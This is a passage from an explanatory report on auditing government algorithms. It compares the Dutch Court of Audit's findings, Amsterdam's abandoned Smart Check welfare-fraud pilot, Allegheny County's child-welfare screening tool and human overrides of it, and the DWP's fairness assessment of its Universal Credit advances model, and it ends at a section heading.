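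| Quality of passport photographs | National Office for Identity Data | Failed on several counts, including outsourcing and no privacy assessment |

The Court chose the nine algorithms because it thought they were likely to have problems, so the six failures do not give a failure rate for Dutch government as a whole. It also left out pilots and systems that were no longer in use. The three that passed were all technically simple. None of the nine was both technically complex and able to make decisions by itself.

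The organisations that failed on IT controls could not show that only authorised staff had access to the data and the algorithm, or could change the algorithm. Without knowing who could have altered the code, nobody can be sure which rules produced a given decision.

The Court found that its auditors could broadly explain how most of the algorithms worked. The passport photo checker, however, had become a black box to the office using it, because the contract with the supplier contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office didn't know which variables the software used, so it could not check whether the software rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often than others. Better contract terms would have solved most of the problem.

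Bias checks were missing in most of the nine cases, so the Court could not rule out that some of the algorithms disadvantaged particular groups, though it did not show that any did. It also found that organisations processing data in bulk often took the absence of error messages as proof that everything was working. That is not proof, because Robodebt would have passed the same test. The Court recommended continuously monitoring agreements with suppliers and checking for bias throughout design and use.

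The minister responsible for digital affairs quickly asked the ministries' information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed the shortcomings. They said yes, and she accepted their answer. This was a form of re-certification, although the officers who gave it worked for the ministries concerned. Some of the organisations disputed the findings, and the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) singled out the replies from the police and the migration department as particularly worrying. The Court can publish findings and make recommendations, but it needed a minister to make them act.

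### Later counts

In October 2024, two years after its first audit, the Court published a wider survey. The 70 organisations it asked were using or had used 433 AI systems, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* summary. Of these, 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments. According to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), around half of the systems had not had a proper risk assessment, and only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms.

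The Court revised its framework in 2024. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, call the framework very detailed but object that it doesn't cover human rights in general. They also object that it groups bias with many other questions about models and data, and would give bias and fairness a separate heading.

Municipalities run welfare in the Netherlands. In *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) found that all ten of the largest municipalities published too little about their algorithms, and all but two missed legal deadlines for answering requests for information. Amsterdam, one of the ten, had nevertheless been unusually open about the system it built to screen welfare applicants.

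### What Smart Check did

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for flagging welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to refer fewer people to investigators, and a smaller share of them wrongly. It projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

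Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The main article is *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), available from the Pulitzer Center, and the technical analysis is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, available from Lighthouse Reports.

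Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each input, and sometimes for pairs of inputs, then adds them into a score. Anyone with the model can therefore see how much each input counted. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 received a closer review.

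According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry for the system, one official was to check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second was to investigate it and a third was to decide. Staff could still refer applications that the model had not flagged. On paper, this is a much stronger human role than Australia's aged-care assessors have.

The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group, the model could learn to copy them.

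### Which kind of fairness

The team tested whether the model treated groups equally, which required choosing what should be equal. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
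| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality on the first three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the last because flags on them were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That choice did not account for the share of each group with nothing to investigate. The second row equals the third multiplied by that share, which, based on the figures, was about 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. If the city had got the second row to 15% for both groups, 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants would still have been flagged, against 28% of blameless Dutch ones. When the shares differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalise both rows. The conflict should be much smaller in live use, because nearly everyone in both groups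 has nothing to investigate.

### The bias found before launch and the correction

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

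The team ran the same test on its caseworkers and found roughly the opposite pattern. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Very few public bodies have such a baseline. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases. Of 600 Western nationals, 270 (45%) deserved investigation, and of 400 non-Western nationals, 240 (60%) did. The overall rate is 51%. In the standard version of the method, each case gets a weight that makes both groups look as if they had that rate:

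| Training cases | Deserved investigation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western nationality | 0.85 | 1.23 |

Nationality was not an input to the model, but inputs such as the number of addresses may correlate with it. Reweighting reduces what the model gains from using them as a proxy. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions, and on past data they gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

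The correction covered only nationality. Parents caring for children full-time were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap. The city had not tested for bias related to parenthood. It also had an early warning about the method from a study that a researcher named Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020. According to CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, the study found that formulas for making algorithms fairer "don't always deliver on their promises".

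### The people who said no

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and dropped some inputs, including age, in response to its criticism. The council still stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It considered it disproportionate to screen everyone when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

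The 3% figure is plausible. If caseworkers flag 7% of cases and fewer than half of the investigations find anything, they catch problems in less than 3.5% of cases, though nobody knows how many they miss. The letter came two months before the team found the bias in its first model. The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. He may have been right, but the group's objection about proportion was sound, and a fairer or more accurate model would not have answered it.

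Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for migration background as a whole might leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that officials would hide behind "digital walls" when applicants tried to get a mistake corrected. A study of benefit recipients, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly.

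The elected city council learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt officials were informing the council rather than asking it.

### The live pilot

The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, from April to July according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time a flag could lead to an investigation.

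The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased them, and its flags were right about as often as caseworkers' were. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. Applicants with children also fared worse.

The accounts differ on how the city compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison relies on caseworkers' earlier performance with different applicants. That makes the finding that the model did no better than people less certain, though the model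 clearly hadn't delivered the promised improvement.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown enormous bias. De Koning's team had wanted about another year of testing but conceded that it could not "definitely" say the system wasn't discriminating. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

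### Why the correction failed on new applicants

The excess of flags is the easier part to explain. The training data contained far too many suspicious cases, which made ordinary applicants look riskier than they were. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of live applications do. If the scores were accurate on the training data, they can be converted by multiplying the odds:

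live odds = training odds × (0.07 / 0.93)

A score of 0.56 then corresponds to a real chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and would have been easy to raise.

A higher threshold might not have removed the bias. Reweighting cancels the link between nationality and suspicion in one set of past cases, which caseworkers had already picked out. If the link is weaker among ordinary applicants, the same weights overcorrect, and the model flags too few people from one group and too many from the other. A test on similar past cases would not reveal this.

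This can't easily explain the result for women, because the city made no correction for gender. The mix of applicants may have changed, or reweighting for nationality may also have shifted the balance between men and women. The officials who judged the flags may have affected the result too. A flag counted as wrong if an official considered it unfounded, and officials may judge differently when a real person's money depends on the decision. Lighthouse Reports could not determine the cause.

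Chance could also explain the difference. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and half were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 80 men and, at a rate 22% higher, 98 women. With a difference of only 18 people, women's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% lower than men's to 61% higher. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the range would be 1% to 47% higher, which only just excludes equal rates. Comparisons by nationality are even less certain if one group is small.

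The pilot is decent evidence that the correction was unreliable, but weak evidence that the model was biased against women. It could not show that the model was fair either. Running it for a year at the same pace would have brought in perhaps 5,000 to 6,000 applications, enough to distinguish a 22% gap from chance, but it would also have exposed several thousand more people to a system that might be discriminating against them. The city could have avoided much of this exposure by repeating its earlier exercise, in which the model scored new applications and experts checked them without consequences for the applicants. That would have taken investigators' time, but testing the reweighted model was far more important than setting a launch date.

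### Whether the pilot was a success

Amsterdam's assurance arguably worked. The city had measured how its caseworkers performed, tested the model before launch, kept testing in live use and stopped the pilot within months when the results were bad. The tax office's risk model, by contrast, ran for seven years. Amsterdam also opened the system to outsiders. European privacy law barred the city from handing over applicants' data, so journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, this was a first. Other public bodies could copy this arrangement, although auditors would have to trust officials to run the tests honestly.

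The evidence trail still had gaps. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data, and some results for the corrected model differed from those in its own bias report. The entry in the public register is worse because it omits the pilot's contrary findings. It marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after stopping the pilot.

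De Zwart thinks the project should never have begun. He says the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea", judging people by data about how others had behaved. Amnesty International (2023) considers it almost impossible to build such a system without bias. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says discrimination can only really be established once it has happened. This is a reason to monitor any system in use, but it also means that the problem comes to light only after it has harmed people.

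The critics have the stronger case about the decision to start the pilot. More than a year beforehand, the council of benefit recipients had asked whether the project was proportionate, and the city responded with bias tests. The approvals the project received concerned how carefully the city was building the model. IJmker complained that nobody had voted on whether profiling applicants was justified. Once the pilot was running, though, the city's monitoring worked as intended, and a city without it would probably still be using the model.

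Amsterdam stopped Smart Check without rejecting algorithms in general. In October 2023, weeks before the announcement, the city government told the local audit office that doing without algorithms was neither possible nor desirable, and gave automated parking checks as an example (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). However, Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser on the project, says the city will not try AI again for welfare applications.

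The applications went back to the caseworkers, who the city's own test had found were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

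## Allegheny County: logged scores and the child-welfare staff who overrode them

Amsterdam stopped its pilot without clearly settling whether the model or the caseworkers judged applications better. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has the records to compare a model with its staff on the same cases. Since August 2016, its Department of Human Services (DHS) has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score reports about children who may be at risk, and has stored both the scores and what staff did next. Some of the scores were wrong for about the first year and a half.

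### One number for a whole family

When a teacher, doctor or relative phones the child-welfare hotline to allege abuse, state law requires the county to investigate. For other calls, mostly about neglect, staff choose whether to send an investigator. A call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family in the county's linked databases, makes a recommendation and then runs the scoring tool. A supervisor sees the recommendation and the score, and makes the final decision.

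The first version of the tool contained two models. One estimated the chance that a child would go into foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. Both used records of earlier child-welfare contact, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for the people named in the call. Each model turned its estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with 5% of cases at each score.

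The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child on the call. If any child scored 18 or more for foster care, the tool also flagged the call as a mandatory investigation. For example, if one child scored 12 for foster care and 9 for a repeat report, and a sibling scored 16 and 19, the screener saw a 19 but no flag, because the highest foster-care score was 16. A supervisor could still override a flag but had to document why.

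*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the latest version of the screening tool, which predicts only removal from home. For the riskiest calls, screeners now see a high-risk notice without a numerical score. For low-scoring calls that involve no young children, the tool recommends against investigating. Investigators never see the score, so a parent can't learn it from the investigator who visits.

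### What staff did with wrong scores

The tool collected its inputs from the county's databases as each call came in. Because of a fault, some queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports might appear to have none. The county eventually found the fault, fixed it and disclosed it.

This gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a test that would have been unethical to set up on purpose. They recalculated the scores from the corrected data and compared them with the scores shown to screeners, most of which were right or nearly right. They excluded calls with no score, calls the county was legally required to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. That left 27,575 records from 11,802 calls, one for each child on each call. If staff had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated calls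 with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not the score was correct.

Screening staff did not simply follow the displayed scores when those scores were wrong. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the others. When a family's correct score called for the mandatory flag, staff were about equally likely to investigate whatever the screen displayed, even if the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations' outcomes also support the screeners' decisions. In the 11 to 15 band, more than half of the investigations of families with understated scores led to services, compared with 15% of the rest.

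Staff were worse at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that displayed a mandatory flag and 57% of those that displayed one by mistake, so they overrode wrong flags more often than right ones. Some of the wrongly flagged families they investigated would have had an investigation anyway.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when available information contradicts it. It can lead an official to miss a case that the system failed to flag, or to act on a false alarm. Allegheny's staff mostly avoided the first mistake but not the second. In a follow-up study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used 23,626 calls from before and after the launch to compare families with the same correct score and similar allegations. A missing flag lowered the odds of an investigation by about a fifth. A wrong flag roughly doubled them, though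 the 95% range runs from no effect to a fourfold increase. The resulting investigations also seem to have led to services less often. They describe the automation bias as slight, which may understate the effect of wrong flags, but the estimate is too imprecise to say much more.

There are reasons not to expect equally good results elsewhere. The fault did not affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed in other ways that staff could see. The error was also easy to work around, because the family's true history was still in the databases that screeners consulted. Errors in those databases would have affected both the staff's decisions and the model's scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed.

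Overriding individual scores did not fix the tool either. Staff could reach a sensible decision about a family without realising the score was faulty, and the tool did not display the inputs that might have alerted them. The county could have run a weekly job that recalculated recent scores and compared them with the stored ones. A few mismatches are normal, because details such as the name of the alleged perpetrator change as a case develops, but a run of false zeros would have stood out within weeks.

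### The records that made the study possible

The researchers needed five fields for each call:

| Stored field | What they could not have learned without it |
|---|---|
| Score shown | Whether staff followed the wrong number. Nobody could reproduce the fault afterwards, so recalculation gave only the correct score. |
| Inputs at that moment | Why the score was wrong. Stored zeros pointed to faulty database queries and not to a change in the model. |
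| Recommendation | Whether staff were overriding a mandatory flag, which the displayed score alone does not reveal. |
| Action taken | Whether staff departed from the tool's advice at all. |
| Later outcome | Whether the overrides were sensible or merely frequent. |

As with benefit claims, the outcome field is always incomplete. For families the county doesn't investigate, researchers have to rely on later reports and removals, which also depend on who is watching the family.

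Small differences in how these records identify children and mark open cases can change an auditor's conclusion about accuracy. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied 51,750 records from after the launch and concluded that the tool alone would have been more accurate than staff using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. The county then told the researchers that their identifier sometimes gave one child several numbers, and that it had a better way to mark families with open cases. With the new data, the sample shrank to 35,697 records and the result reversed, to 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) withdrew any claim about which was more accurate.

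### Racial gaps with and without staff

Cheng and colleagues' main subject was race, and that finding survived the new data. They compared what staff did with a hypothetical policy of investigating every call that scored 15 or more. The corrected figures are:

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
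| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The researchers also watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors in 2021. Staff weighed the allegation itself, which the model did not consider, and discounted history they thought irrelevant. One worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) said that a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

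The size of the gap for the tool alone is somewhat uncertain. The researchers chose the cut-off of 15 partly because it would have produced about as many investigations as staff opened. But in the corrected data, the hypothetical policy covers 58% of children, while staff investigated about 47%. If the county had investigated only the calls with a mandatory flag, the gap would still have been 11.7 points, so the direction of the result looks solid. Another weakness is that the analysis uses corrected scores throughout, so some of the apparent disagreements from before 2018 are with scores that staff never saw.

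Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to decide alone. They instead compare staff decisions made with the tool to those made before it was introduced. Before the tool, calls about Black children led to an investigation 10.9 percentage points more often than calls about white children. They estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals from home within three months. Two of the three authors built the tool and still work with the county, as they disclose. The paper is careful, though, and its results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues'. Staff using the tool had a smaller racial gap than staff without it, and a much smaller one than the tool would have had alone.

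The two papers suggest different lessons about overrides. Rittenhouse and colleagues find most of the improvement among the highest-scoring calls, where the tool recommends an investigation by default and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline. The racial gap in investigations fell by 6 points for these calls. They think the default limited the influence of individual screeners' bias. The same default would have made it harder for staff to reject the wrong flags of 2016 and 2017, although supervisors still turned down an investigation for 21% of flagged children in Cheng and colleagues' original data. Requiring a documented reason for an override, as Allegheny did, seems a decent compromise, especially if someone reviews the reasons.

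### The ACLU's critique and the county's replies

In 2023, researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) published *The Devil is in the Details*, a critique of the values built into the tool's design. According to *Incident 502* in the AI Incident Database, the analysis found higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. HRDAG (2023) wrote that the ACLU and the US Justice Department had both become concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. A parent can stop using drugs or finish treatment but cannot remove the record of it. Staff can discount such a record in one case, as the worker did with the old prison term, but the model will count it again the next time someone calls.

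Using one score for a whole family raises a similar problem. Scores of 18 to 20 should cover about 15% of cases, yet the mandatory flag applied to 26% of children in Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data. Much of the difference probably arises because one high-scoring child flags the whole call. This rule also makes a flag more likely for larger families, and Rittenhouse and colleagues note that calls about Black children tend to involve more children. An override log is unlikely to expose this kind of problem, because every score is correct under the tool's rules.

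The tool's latest model predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home, although the county's web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Removal depends partly on the county's own investigators, so the model could reproduce their biases, as Amsterdam's could reproduce those of its caseworkers. The county has known about this objection since at least 2019, when Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* included the question "Doesn't the AFST just predict child welfare system decision-making?"

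The county's best reply is that critics should compare the tool with the alternatives. Allegheny County DHS (2024) notes that most agencies use manual risk checklists, and that about two-thirds of states have a version of the same checklist. A flawed tool may well be better than Allegheny's practice before 2016, when screeners had access to the databases but little guidance on how to use them, and the county could not check whether anyone had looked.

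The county also cites its evaluations. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) includes a September 2023 summary of the second evaluation, which Stanford researchers led. The summary describes "striking alignment" between three studies that found smaller racial gaps. This overstates the Stanford results. The evaluation estimated that the gap in investigations fell by 32% and that the gap in removals disappeared, but neither change was statistically significant. The period after the launch also overlapped with the pandemic. The reduction in the gap in case openings was significant, and much larger than among abuse cases, where staff did not use the score.

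Parents had less influence over the tool than the researchers did. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the county's claim that it prioritized community engagement. The county held six meetings specifically about the project, but its process evaluation listed the stakeholders as staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge.

### Whether human review usually works

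The evidence on bail judges is less encouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* estimates that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. A rule that lets officials override a system is therefore very weak evidence that their overrides help, and an agency has to measure the effect for its own staff.

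Allegheny's good result may no longer hold. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether screeners hired after the launch would correct faulty scores as well as their predecessors did. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) gives some reason to doubt it, because less-experienced screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior staff who had worked without the tool. This is a problem only when the scores are wrong. But turnover in these jobs is high, and ten years after the launch, probably few screeners remain who learned the job without a score.

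More recent studies test whether a score changes decisions, which is easier to study than whether staff notice a wrong score. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with child-protection staff, found that access to a score reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access also reduced hospital visits for injuries, perhaps because the score let staff concentrate on the details of the allegation. This is promising, but about 4% of the children in that agency's cases were Black, whereas about half of the calls in Allegheny involved Black children.

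Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limit let staff see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, morning teams opened somewhat fewer investigations of low-risk families, with no clear effect on riskier ones. The effect was strongest in the first few months and then faded, which an evaluation limited to those months would have missed. Staff who have stopped paying attention to scores lose the benefit of good ones, although they also avoid being misled by faulty ones.

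In late October 2026, Allegheny's website still described the tool as supporting staff decisions. The county's second evaluation uses data up to March 2021, and Rittenhouse and colleagues' main sample ends in September 2019. The county says it also does internal quality assurance. The county could repeat De-Arteaga and colleagues' test by recalculating recent scores, finding any that were wrong and checking how its current screeners responded to them.

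## United Kingdom: yearly fairness assessments of a benefit fraud model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) hides its model's results from the caseworkers who review the flagged requests, and mixes in some requests that the model did not flag. In Allegheny County, by contrast, screening staff see the model's score, or at least a warning based on it. The DWP has also published figures on how often the model flags people of different ages and nationalities, and how often caseworkers then refuse the request. It deserves credit for doing so with few precedents, although the figures cover a single year and leave out the numbers a reader would most want.

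### From a request for money to a caseworker

People who claim Universal Credit wait several weeks for their first payment. Those who can't manage until then can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the amount of that payment. In 2024-25 the DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

Quick loans to new applicants attract fraud. By the end of 2019 the DWP had detected around 100,000 suspicious requests, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to its data protection assessment for the model. Caseworkers used to see applicants in person before paying, and fraud rose sharply when the pandemic stopped those meetings.

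DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a classifier that estimates, before any money is paid, the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent, using details of the claim. High-risk requests go straight to a caseworker, who looks at all the available information and approves or declines the advance. A claimant who is refused can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end the underlying Universal Credit claim.

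The DWP's main safeguard is that a person always makes the decision. The caseworker sees no risk rating and doesn't know whether the model sent the file, because the same queue contains a control group of other requests. This is a sensible precaution against the automation bias that Allegheny's staff showed towards wrong flags. How well it works depends on what share of the files come from the model, which the DWP has not published. If nearly all of them did, caseworkers would soon learn to treat every file as suspicious.

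Hiding the flag also means that caseworkers don't know why a request looked risky and can't explain it to the claimant. Claimants can appeal against a refusal in the usual way, but they have no separate process for challenging the model's part in it. If a wrong flag only delays an advance, the claimant has no refusal to appeal against.

### Quarterly checks and one set of figures

The National Audit Office raised the risks of machine learning in a report on the accounts of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The DWP had trained the model on past claims and fraud referrals, as part of an advanced analytics programme costing about £70 million over three years. Its own data protection advisers recognised that this data could carry over the biases and mistakes of earlier investigators, and advised the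 project team to test the model continuously in case discrimination developed over time.

The public learned the results of this testing slowly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked the DWP to report every year on how its data analytics affected vulnerable claimants and people with protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability. In its July 2024 annual report, the DWP wrote that a fairness analysis had raised no immediate concerns, but it withheld the analysis in case fraudsters could use it. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, called this very disappointing. It had already written to the DWP on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, another charity, setting out eight possible grounds for a legal challenge.

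The Public Law Project then obtained the February 2024 analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an 11-page document that reported statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The disparities appeared both in whom the model flagged and in what caseworkers decided. But the DWP had blacked out so much that readers could not tell which age groups the model flagged more often. The analysis also did not discuss automation bias.

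In the same document, the DWP promised to repeat the analysis every quarter and decide each time whether to keep the model running. Instead, it published one assessment for the year to March 2025, on 17 July 2025.

### How the DWP measures a disparity

DWP's published assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares groups by relative likelihood, which is one group's rate divided by a comparison group's rate. If the model flags 12% of requests from one group and 8% from the comparison group, the relative likelihood is 12 / 8 = 1.5. Equal rates give 1. DWP uses the largest group for comparison because that makes the estimates more reliable.

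It then checks whether chance could explain the difference and whether the difference is large enough to matter. It judges size by the four-fifths rule, which counts a result below 0.80 or above 1.25 as "notable". Because 1 / 0.80 = 1.25, swapping the groups doesn't change whether a result is notable.

The DWP calculates one ratio for referrals, the share of a group's requests that the model flags, and another for correct referrals, the share of those flagged requests that a caseworker refuses.

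| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

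Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

For claimants under 35, the model flags more requests and caseworkers also refuse a larger share of the flagged ones. The DWP regards this as a sign that the model is finding real fraud. For those aged 45 and over, the model also flags more requests, but caseworkers refuse a smaller share of them. A request from someone aged 55 to 65 was 2.8 times as likely to be flagged, but a flagged request from that group was only 58% as likely to be refused. The DWP conceded that for these ages the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it.

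The figure of 49.24 is less alarming than it looks because people over 65 made up only 0.1% of the data. They can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or a transfer from tax credits. The DWP withholds the share of requests that the model flags, but the ratio can be used to calculate an upper limit. The model can't flag more than 100% of requests from the oldest group, so it can't flag more than 100 / 49.24 = 2.03% of requests from people aged 35 to 44. Applying the other ratios gives a ceiling of just under 4% for all requests, whatever the mix of ages. This supports the department's argument that the model doesn't flag the great majority of claimants.

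### What the ratios leave out

A relative likelihood of 2 could mean 2% against 1%, or 80% against 40%. The DWP published ratios but not the rates behind them, so a reader can't work out how many people the model delayed for no good reason. Suppose the model flags 2% of requests from the comparison group and caseworkers refuse 10% of those. The published ratios would then give:

| Per 10,000 requests | Comparison group | Aged 55 to 65 | Non-UK nationals |
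|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 560 | 454 |
| Flagged and refused | 20 | 32 | 44 |
| Flagged but approved | 180 | 528 | 410 |

The bottom row matters most to honest claimants. The model flagged non-UK nationals much more often than UK nationals, so 410 in every 10,000 had an approved request held up, against 180 UK nationals, even though flags on the two groups were right about as often. The ratio would be at least 2.27 to 1 whatever rates the example used. For people aged 55 to 65 it is 2.9 to 1, and it would be about 4 to 1 if half of the comparison group's flags were right. The model would fail on both nationality and age under the measure Amsterdam chose for its welfare pilot, which is wrong flags as a share of each group.

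The DWP's test for a "good" outcome is also too easy to pass, because it requires only that the two ratios move in the same direction. Couples passed with a ratio of 0.83 for referrals and 0.24 for correct referrals. A flag on a couple was about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person, yet the model flagged couples only 17% less often. That looks like poor targeting, and the mismatch is bigger than the one for people aged 45 to 54, which led the DWP to promise to retrain the model.

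The DWP chose the stricter method in one respect, by comparing the share of each group that the model flags. If it had compared the share that the model leaves alone, the ratio for non-UK nationals in the example would have been 95.46 / 98 = 0.97, which is well within the limits, and the gap would not have counted as notable.

The DWP has not specified a result that would lead it to switch the model off, although British central guidance covers parity limits for government as a whole. The department found notable disparities, judged that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination, and decided it was reasonable to continue. That decision may have been right, but readers cannot tell from the assessment which result would have been unacceptable.

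### A refusal is not proof of fraud

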